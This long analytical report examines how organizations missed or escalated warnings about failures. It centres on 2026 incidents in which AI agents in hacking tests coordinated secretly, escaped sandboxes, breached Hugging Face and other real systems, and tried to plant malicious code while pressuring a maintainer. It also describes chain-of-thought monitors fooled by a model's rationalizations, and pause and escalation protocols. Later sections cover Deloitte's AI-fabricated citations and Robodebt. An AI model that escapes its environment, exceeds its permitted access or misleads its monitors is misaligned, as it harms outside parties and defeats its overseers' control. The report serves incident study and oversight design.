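In late May, the team saw agents communicating with each other and accessing the internet, the same two behaviors that made the July attack possible. OpenAI has not said whether the team reported them to anyone. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released with the technical report, OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

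The clearest loss of information occurred between June 27 and July 5. The June responders had correctly identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the takeover of the same service did not know the board existed.

One likely reason is that the behavior was not clearly any one team's responsibility. Security staff look for intruders and the flaws that let them in, while alignment researchers study whether models do what their developers intend. Agents that pass each other notes and take over a server concern both groups, and OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior does not always fit its existing incident categories. In July the responders treated the takeover as a security problem and closed the route the agents had used. This helped, but the models kept looking for other routes.

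It is also unclear who had the authority to stop a test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required, which suggests that the decision was someone else's, perhaps the researchers who wanted the results. Responders who can only advise have less reason to argue for a stop, and once they say none is needed, researchers have little reason to ask again.

### What executives had heard

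According to OpenAI, the breakdown was mainly between the people who saw the signals and the leaders who handle incidents. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) traces part of it to top executives. It reports that two employees warned them by email, months before the breach, that the newest models were not being monitored adequately during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

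*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, adds that the two employees said no further security procedures followed. Staff also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognizes that it needs to improve faster.

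Like the petition at Meta, the emails warned of a weakness and did not report an incident, but they were more specific. OpenAI has systems that monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI later found that these monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the breach. The emails may have concerned other tests, but they described the same kind of gap.

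Release dates explain only part of the decision to continue, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July.

If the newspaper's account is right, the failure also originated at the governance level, and a better route for warnings would not have removed that cause, because the two employees reached people with the authority to act. Those people declined, as NASA's managers did when engineers asked for images of the damage to *Columbia*.

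### How much of this is hindsight

In the technical report it published on August 26, OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the summary published the same day, OpenAI writes that they "should have", admitting fault rather than only the possibility of an earlier response.

The June 27 decision can be reasonably defended. ExploitGym tests whether models can hack, so the responders had reason to expect hacking during the run. They may have correctly dismissed many similar alerts before, though OpenAI has not published how many. Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by outside researchers, traces the attack to runs that OpenAI started on July 7 or later.

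However, the responders knew at the time that agents meant to work alone were communicating and moving through the network. That was a reason to stop the run even apart from safety, because a test in which agents share answers no longer measures what each can do alone. The decision resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, though one decision is not enough to show a pattern.

The argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker for what happened after July 5. By then the responders had evidence of an administrator-level takeover of a company system, and tests of the same kind resumed two days later. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild, so OpenAI should have tested the repair harder before restarting the work, even though it could reasonably believe that it had closed the routes it knew about.

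The late-May sighting was the weakest signal, since it may have looked like one agent behaving oddly, but acting on it would probably have helped most. The model behind the breach was in training around that time. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this behavior became more common in one of the training runs behind this model. An investigation in May might have changed what the model learned, but by late June it could only have changed how OpenAI tested the model.

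### The new escalation rules

OpenAI is adding a protocol for *misaligned* models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, to its plan for safety incidents. The protocol will define which behaviors staff must escalate and how severe each one is. OpenAI's examples are trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, and getting past another company's security controls. The activity of June 27 would have fit at least the first two. The protocol is meant to cover warnings from employees, such as those on the team that noticed something in May, as well as automated alerts.

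The plan will also specify which teams must join a response, so that security staff do not handle a misbehaving model alone. It will define who can decide to pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 without understanding what the agents had been doing.

OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a paging system meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test continued unless someone made the case for stopping it.

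On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours later, at 17:37. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Under the new rule, responders would have paused the tests by 13:03, before the agents read the secrets, even if they had used both half-hours in full. This assumes that the alert would have received OpenAI's highest severity rating and that responders could have stopped every run at once. OpenAI is still developing the tools for such a shutdown.

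The rule might not have changed the outcome on June 27, because if the responders had regarded hacking as normal in a hacking test, they could have called the alert a false positive and let the run continue. The rule's effect therefore depends on how OpenAI defines a false positive. A safer definition would treat an alert as real whenever an agent crosses a test's boundary, whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

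A pause does little harm compared with a breach. Suppose a team receives 50 severe alerts in three months and cannot rule any of them out within the half hour. If each pause lasts two hours, the team loses 100 hours of computing on the affected runs. Preventing one intrusion would justify that loss, but researchers with a deadline will still notice the 50 interruptions. For now OpenAI only "expects" responders to pause, so the rule relies on people following it under pressure. The company is also working on a system that would end a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

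### A test run after the fact

OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It tested this by running its monitors over records of the incident after it knew what had happened. OpenAI also writes that, during its investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behavior involved. If the deployed version includes those improvements, the result may overstate how well the monitor would detect a new incident. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in tuning the monitor and would also report how many harmless runs it flags.

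Even if the claim is exactly right, an extra day of warning is valuable only if the person who receives the page can stop the run and is willing to. The June 27 alert reached OpenAI's responders two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the new monitor would have paged them. Chain-of-thought monitoring may help mainly by showing responders what the agents are trying to do, which network alerts reveal only indirectly.

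### What outsiders have checked

Two employees of METR, a research organization, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the models' behavior. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze the records.

The review does not test OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excludes the late-May sighting, and nearly all the records the researchers read date from July 7 or later. The review also did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR also acknowledges pressure from the worry that a harsh review might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders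 in again, but it stands by its conclusions.

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents at AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. Such an investigation would need access to staff and internal messages, as well as model records, to establish who knew what in May and June.

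Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. OpenAI has also begun to publish more. In September it disclosed six further incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, according to The New York Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

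### Rules and culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him saying AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed the pace of OpenAI's launches and called for the rigor of a nuclear plant. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

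OpenAI releases models gradually, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's more specific objection, that this trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach as an example.

The breach supports Robinson in one respect. Trial and error works only if a company learns from its small failures before a large one, and OpenAI had at least three chances to learn between late May and July 7. But at a slower company, the same information could also have failed to get from on-call staff to leaders. Robinson also wrote about launches, while the breach came from internal tests, mostly of a model that nobody planned to launch.

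OpenAI has also accepted delays. It paused some training after the breach, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It later paused the release of GPT-6.1, according to 杨. But these decisions followed a public embarrassment, so they do not show how the company would treat a warning that nobody outside it had heard about.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. Having one person in charge of both could help a researcher who notices something odd reach someone who can stop the work more quickly, but that person is also responsible for the research that a pause would delay. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI then disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the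 work among other teams. OpenAI disputes this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Most of OpenAI's remedies are procedures, although Robinson's complaint is about culture. Culture still affects how the 30-minute rule works, because a responder who fears blame for delaying a launch will look harder for a reason to call an alert false. OpenAI could provide evidence on this by publishing how many severe alerts its responders have received since August, how many led to a pause, and how many dismissed alerts later proved real.

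## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: tests that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, also disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during hacking tests.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were both running capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data, the "flag", in a simulated network and the agent must break in and retrieve it. Both had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most a model could do. That left the test environment as the main barrier between the agents and outside computers.

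### An internet connection nobody had checked

Anthropic ran some of its tests in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection until late July.

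Neither company's account explains who misunderstood whom. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions, which suggests that the two companies had no reliable shared record of them. As in Iyer's boundary failures, one side relied on a condition that the other was supposed to supply. Trying to open any public website from inside the environment would have exposed the error before the first run.

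Irregular also wrongly assumed that the name of a fictional target company in one scenario was not in use. It had checked for real companies and websites with that name but missed a little-known domain. This would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but with an open connection some models found the real site and broke into it. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, though it does not blame the deadline for either mistake. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of its repairs.

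In April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide security effort that drew in about 150 product engineers, and the company set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. That same month, its models were using an open connection at a partner. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all."

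### Months to notice, a day to find

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months or more. Anthropic got through to two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

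The transcripts already existed, and OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search them. This is good evidence for the structural view of detection, because the failure took months to surface, yet people found it in a day once they looked.

Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. If it had picked 1% of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including any of the six would have been about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more often than not. Random checks suit a refund agent that makes hundreds of errors a month, but they work poorly for something this rare. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The intrusions also tended to come hundreds of steps into a run, among attacks that the exercise called for, so an ordinary security monitor would have flagged the legitimate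 hacking too.

The July review relied on a search by an AI agent, which overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, which leaves the total at four incidents and seven runs.

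OpenAI had been using the same faulty environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on July 29 that OpenAI models had also exploited a real website during a test. Anthropic had notified Irregular two days earlier. OpenAI's disclosure of one intrusion had prompted a review at Anthropic, which apparently led to the discovery of another intrusion by OpenAI's own models. A shared supplier can pass the same fault to all its customers, but it can also warn them all when one customer finds it.

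### A risk decision made for weaker models

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28. Most of these actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

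On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI detected the problem after about three days at most, far sooner than Anthropic did, but partly by luck. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had nothing in place to watch the test as it ran. An agent that attacked outsiders without using Tor might have continued for longer.

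AISI may not have been the first to notice, either. Someone publicly challenged the malicious code, and the agent responded by editing its earlier posts, so the challenge must have come before AISI stopped the run. The maintainer refused the code. As at Hugging Face, outsiders could recognize an attack without knowing whose agent was behind it.

AISI writes that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier generations of models, but "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The original decision may well have been sound, because an agent that cannot set up an email account can do little harm to a software project, even with open internet access. The risk then grew with each new model, although nobody changed the setup. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the ones in which agents practiced hacking.

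### One public warning and two responses

In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that AISI ran this test the week after OpenAI's disclosure. He argues that the incident would not have happened if AISI had immediately required live monitoring and the ability to stop an agent.

The dates support him. AISI's test began four days after the disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. Both organizations had the same public warning, but only Anthropic paused in time.

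The comparison is somewhat unfair to AISI, though. Anthropic stopped after finding signs of internet access in its own transcripts, and AISI had no such finding. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw, which could have looked like a different problem to an organization that had deliberately left the connection open. AISI also could not have built the safeguards in four days. It promised them on August 4 and reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on October 1 that they were in place. But in late July it could have postponed the test or cut off the internet, and either would have been enough.

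AISI has since also scanned around 40,000 transcripts from its past work for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Why the two origins need different checks

Checking before every run that the internet connection was set up as intended would have caught Anthropic's problem, because Anthropic intended no connection. The same check would have missed AISI's problem, since AISI's setup was as intended. To catch it, someone would have had to ask whether the institute would still choose that setup for the models it was about to test.

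Anthropic's August changes mostly address the first question. Anthropic now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the environment offline by default and to verify this before each evaluation. Partners should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. A monitor should follow each run live and, if the agent leaves the permitted area, end the run and alert a person.

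Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact is false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as fake. An instruction is much weaker protection than a closed connection, as the PocketOS and Replit cases showed.

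AISI's main organizational change addresses the second question. Its staff must now justify internet access for these tests, which used to be the default. A default can go unexamined for years, so requiring a fresh justification makes staff more likely to reconsider access when a stronger model arrives.

The two cases partly overlap. Anthropic concedes that a test range with only fictional targets can appear low-risk and that it has to change how it judges such threats as models improve, so an outdated judgment contributed to its case too. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to treat the exercise as having no permitted solution.

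### The models as a rival cause

AISI reports that in some runs the agent targeted outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Organizational factors alone do not easily explain this behavior, although those runs still had open internet access and no live monitoring.

The results also varied sharply by model. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) confirms that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. AISI tested all seven under the same monitoring. The runs differed because AISI was comparing two test ranges and some prompts had errors, but those errors would have to be very unevenly distributed across the models to explain the whole gap.

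AISI's researchers then replayed the worst incident in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the internet was real and that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue from each edited summary and, in separate sessions, asked it directly about the target.

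After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not permitted, but it attacked anyway. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers then added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These replays support both explanations. Information about the target did not change the model's conduct, so the attack did not simply result from a misleading test setup. But an explicit ban cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, and AISI had given its agents no explicit rule about how they could use the internet. Such a rule might have prevented most of the attempts. The 12% figure is rough, since with 25 samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and the experiment starts from a single point in a single run.

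A broader test by the same researchers used 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the choice of model explained only 2% of the variation in harm. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent can erase a database by running a routine test, but attacking a software project takes many deliberate steps, so a more cautious model has many chances to stop.

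Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because the model usually stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

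In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, an explanation that suited a company selling the model. It revised that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. The lack of isolation and the models' behavior therefore both meet the definition of an origin, since the open connection did no damage until a model used it against someone.

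The models' conduct explains less about the timing of discovery. The January and April incidents surfaced when Anthropic searched the right transcripts. The important exception is that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. AISI's alert responded to network traffic, which looks the same whatever the model writes. A company that relies only on reasoning monitors could therefore take longer to notice misconduct by a model that rationalizes well.

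AISI had to take the model as it was, but Anthropic had trained it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. In August the company suspected that such flaws, which can reward a model for cheating, had contributed to the incidents. If so, a cause that looks technological began partly in an overloaded review process. But Anthropic's September investigation found no definite root cause, and the model's tendency to rationalize did not increase during training.

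### Outside review

Both organizations turned to METR, which had also examined the OpenAI breach. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes METR's access for safety reviews as equivalent to an employee's. These terms are much broader than those of METR's six-day visit to OpenAI. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

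METR also published a separate, much lighter review on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Transcripts can show what the agents did. To learn why Anthropic and Irregular each believed the connection was closed, or who at AISI could have reopened the decision on internet access, METR would need to interview staff and read the messages they exchanged before the tests.

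## Commonwealth Bank, Deloitte Australia and Robodebt: errors raised by outsiders

Hugging Face had its own security staff to investigate the attack on its systems. Most people harmed by a faulty tool have no investigators, and even if they notice the mistake, they need a way to make the organization respond. Outsiders found a way in three Australian cases. A labor union confronted Commonwealth Bank, a university researcher exposed errors by Deloitte Australia, and welfare recipients challenged the government over Robodebt. The bank and the consultancy admitted their errors within weeks, but the government took more than four years.

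### Forty-five jobs and 2,000 phone calls

In late July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that a new AI "voice bot" had made 45 customer service jobs unnecessary. Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) reports that the bank planned to cut 90 jobs in total. The bot triaged incoming calls (iTnews, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*), and the bank said it had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*).

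Call center staff told their union, the Finance Sector Union, the opposite. The union writes in *WIN* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It also says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. In August, the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On August 21, while the dispute was still before the commission, the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. Staff could keep their roles, move to other roles or leave voluntarily. The bank admitted it had not fully considered the needs of the business, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

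The Market Online reports as fact that calls rose. The bank's admission is narrower, and the union had an interest in opposing the cuts. The two claims may not conflict. Suppose staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week, and customers now make 53,000, of which the bot handles 2,000. Staff then answer 51,000, which is 1,000 more than before but 2,000 fewer than they would without the bot. A manager who counts only the calls the bot handled will see a saving even though the staff have a longer queue.

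Even if the bank's figure was right, it was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. If an average call takes six minutes, 2,000 calls take 200 hours, which is the work of about five full-time employees at 38 hours a week. The calls would have to average about 51 minutes to occupy 45 full-time employees. The bank may have expected other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had sorted the callers, but it has not published the calculation behind the cuts.

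The bot may have worked as intended. Management misjudged how many people the bank still needed, so the failure began at the governance level and surfaced at the team level, among staff who could see their own queues. Some managers probably knew too, because somebody had to offer the overtime and put the team leaders on the phones. Anyone planning the cuts could have checked the claimed fall in calls against the bank's overtime records.

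The call center staff reported the problem, unlike the nurses who worked around shortages without telling anyone. Their union could then challenge the bank's figures before a tribunal, which an individual employee could not easily have done. The bank backed down before the tribunal had decided who was right about the calls.

### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system for enforcing the obligations of people on welfare. The contract was worth A$440,000 (about US$290,000), according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte delivered its final report on July 4, 2025, and the department published it that month.

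Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, he concluded at once that either an AI had invented it or it was "the world's best kept secret". Crawford confirmed that the book did not exist. The *Australian Financial Review* published the story on August 22, seven weeks after Deloitte delivered the report.

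Deloitte explained the error in a letter dated September 2, which appears in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. The client had approved one use of generative AI, a set of ChatGPT-based tools for analyzing the compliance system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI assistant, to prepare the report for publication. The team had the AI shorten a summary of a court case, and complete and format the draft citations using a list of sources and a style guide. Asking the AI to complete citations was risky because a language model may make up a plausible title or page number when it lacks the real one.

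Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not all. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had also looked at the footnotes. Its *Documents Released Under FOI* include a July 1 email in which an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues". Nine were broken web links and three concerned page numbers. This check could not have exposed the invented book, because the book's citation had no link.

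After the newspaper asked questions, department staff checked the references one by one against their sources. They marked many as needing review, some for small errors such as a wrong year, and wrote beside one article, "This report does not exist". Looking up the titles was tedious but required little expertise, so the department could have done it in July. But it had paid Deloitte for independent, expert work and expected the firm to have checked the references already.

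### Deloitte's corrections and refund

On August 22, Deloitte assured the department that the errors affected only the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about two sentences that Deloitte had attributed to "Justice Davis", with a citation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, and the order contained neither those sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers.

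The department published a revised report on October 3. Deloitte had removed more than a dozen false references and rewritten the reference list, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). It had also corrected the summary of the court case and added a disclosure that it had used generative AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte described the disclosure as concerning the code-analysis tools that the client had approved, and did not mention the tools that had produced the false citations.

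The two sides also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed privately. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, of the "nature and cause" of the errors. The client's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, objected in a letter that her department later released. She wrote that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause, and that the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked Deloitte to repay the last installment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the contract, and it did. In December 2025, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's status as an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

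In the *Australian Financial Review*, Karp reported that the corrected report contained new citation errors and that two academics questioned why it cited their work at all. Deloitte had prepared these citations by hand, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. In its first list of corrections, the firm had replaced the invented Crawford book with the same real book chapter in six footnotes. The original footnotes gave page numbers and the replacements gave none, so a reader could not tell which passage supported which statement. The AI may have garbled references to a source the team had used, or the team may have made statements without a source and looked for one afterwards, which people can also do without AI.

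Deloitte and the department maintain that the errors did not affect the findings. A critic quoted by RealKM replied that nobody can trust recommendations based on such a method. Both positions go too far. Much of the review concerned the system's code, and an invented law book does not make that analysis wrong. But a reader who has found one invented source has good reason to doubt the parts that rely on legal and academic literature.

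There is no public evidence that anyone at Deloitte or the department knew before August that the references were false. Deloitte's team knew that an AI had completed them. If the team had told the department this, the official who tested the links might have looked up the books as well.

Deloitte has also given two accounts of its internal review. On September 2 it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output and missed some errors. In a letter of apology on October 14, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If staff skipped the review, the firm needs to enforce it. If they carried it out and still missed a book that does not exist, the firm needs to change the review, for example by requiring someone to open every source.

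### The same mistake at a law firm

On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. A week later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, learned that the motion contained material invented by AI. In an April 18 letter to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), he apologized and thanked another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, for pointing out the problem. Boies Schiller was opposing counsel, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026).

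Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and were told in training to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that a separate citation review had also missed the errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related filings. The errors include wrong page numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. The firm attributed some of them to human error.

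Deloitte had trained its staff too, so training was not enough at either firm. Above the Law suggests that people edit less carefully when AI has done more of the work before they see it. This is plausible, but the article offers no data.

Sullivan & Cromwell and Deloitte made similar mistakes that surfaced at different speeds. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case in a motion, because finding a false one helps their client. They alerted Sullivan & Cromwell within a week. Deloitte's report had no opposing party to check it, and its errors surfaced only when a reader happened to know Crawford's work. This fits the structural view that failures surface sooner where somebody has the job of looking for them. But this is only one pair of cases, and a short motion is easier to check than a 237-page report.

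Other consultancies have had similar trouble. KPMG withdrew a report that appeared to contain many AI errors, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026). An Accenture paper allegedly contained up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies, according to Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026).

### Robodebt: an average treated as income

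The court order that Deloitte misquoted came from a lawsuit over Robodebt, an automated program that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Robodebt predates current AI and needed only simple arithmetic, but it is one of the best-documented failures of an automated system because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated it. The government gave the commission over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

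People on welfare reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services every fortnight, and their payments depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program compared the two:

1. It took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that income equally over the fortnights of the year.
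3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on welfare.
4. If the average was higher, it asked the person to prove that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person could not, the department demanded repayment.

The second step gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on welfare, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the program calculates her earnings as A$1,000 in every fortnight.

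To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that welfare pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone who earns A$1,000 in a fortnight then loses A$450 and should receive A$50. The program calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

She could clear herself with payslips, if she still had them. Robodebt covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed records more than five years old. If she had none, the department treated the average as her real income. This is a boundary failure in Iyer's sense. The annual figure could be accurate, but nobody could work out from it what she earned in any one fortnight.

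According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. In 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. When the Royal Commission's report came out, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its description of the program as "crude and cruel" (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

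### Five years of warnings

Lawyers questioned Robodebt before it began, and the warnings continued until it ended.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Legal advice to the Department of Social Services that averaging might not comply with the law | The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| January 2015 | An official's draft email that current policy and law did not support the proposal | Somebody toned down the wording |
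| Early 2016 | A compliance officer's complaint to her supervisor and a help desk | The program expanded |
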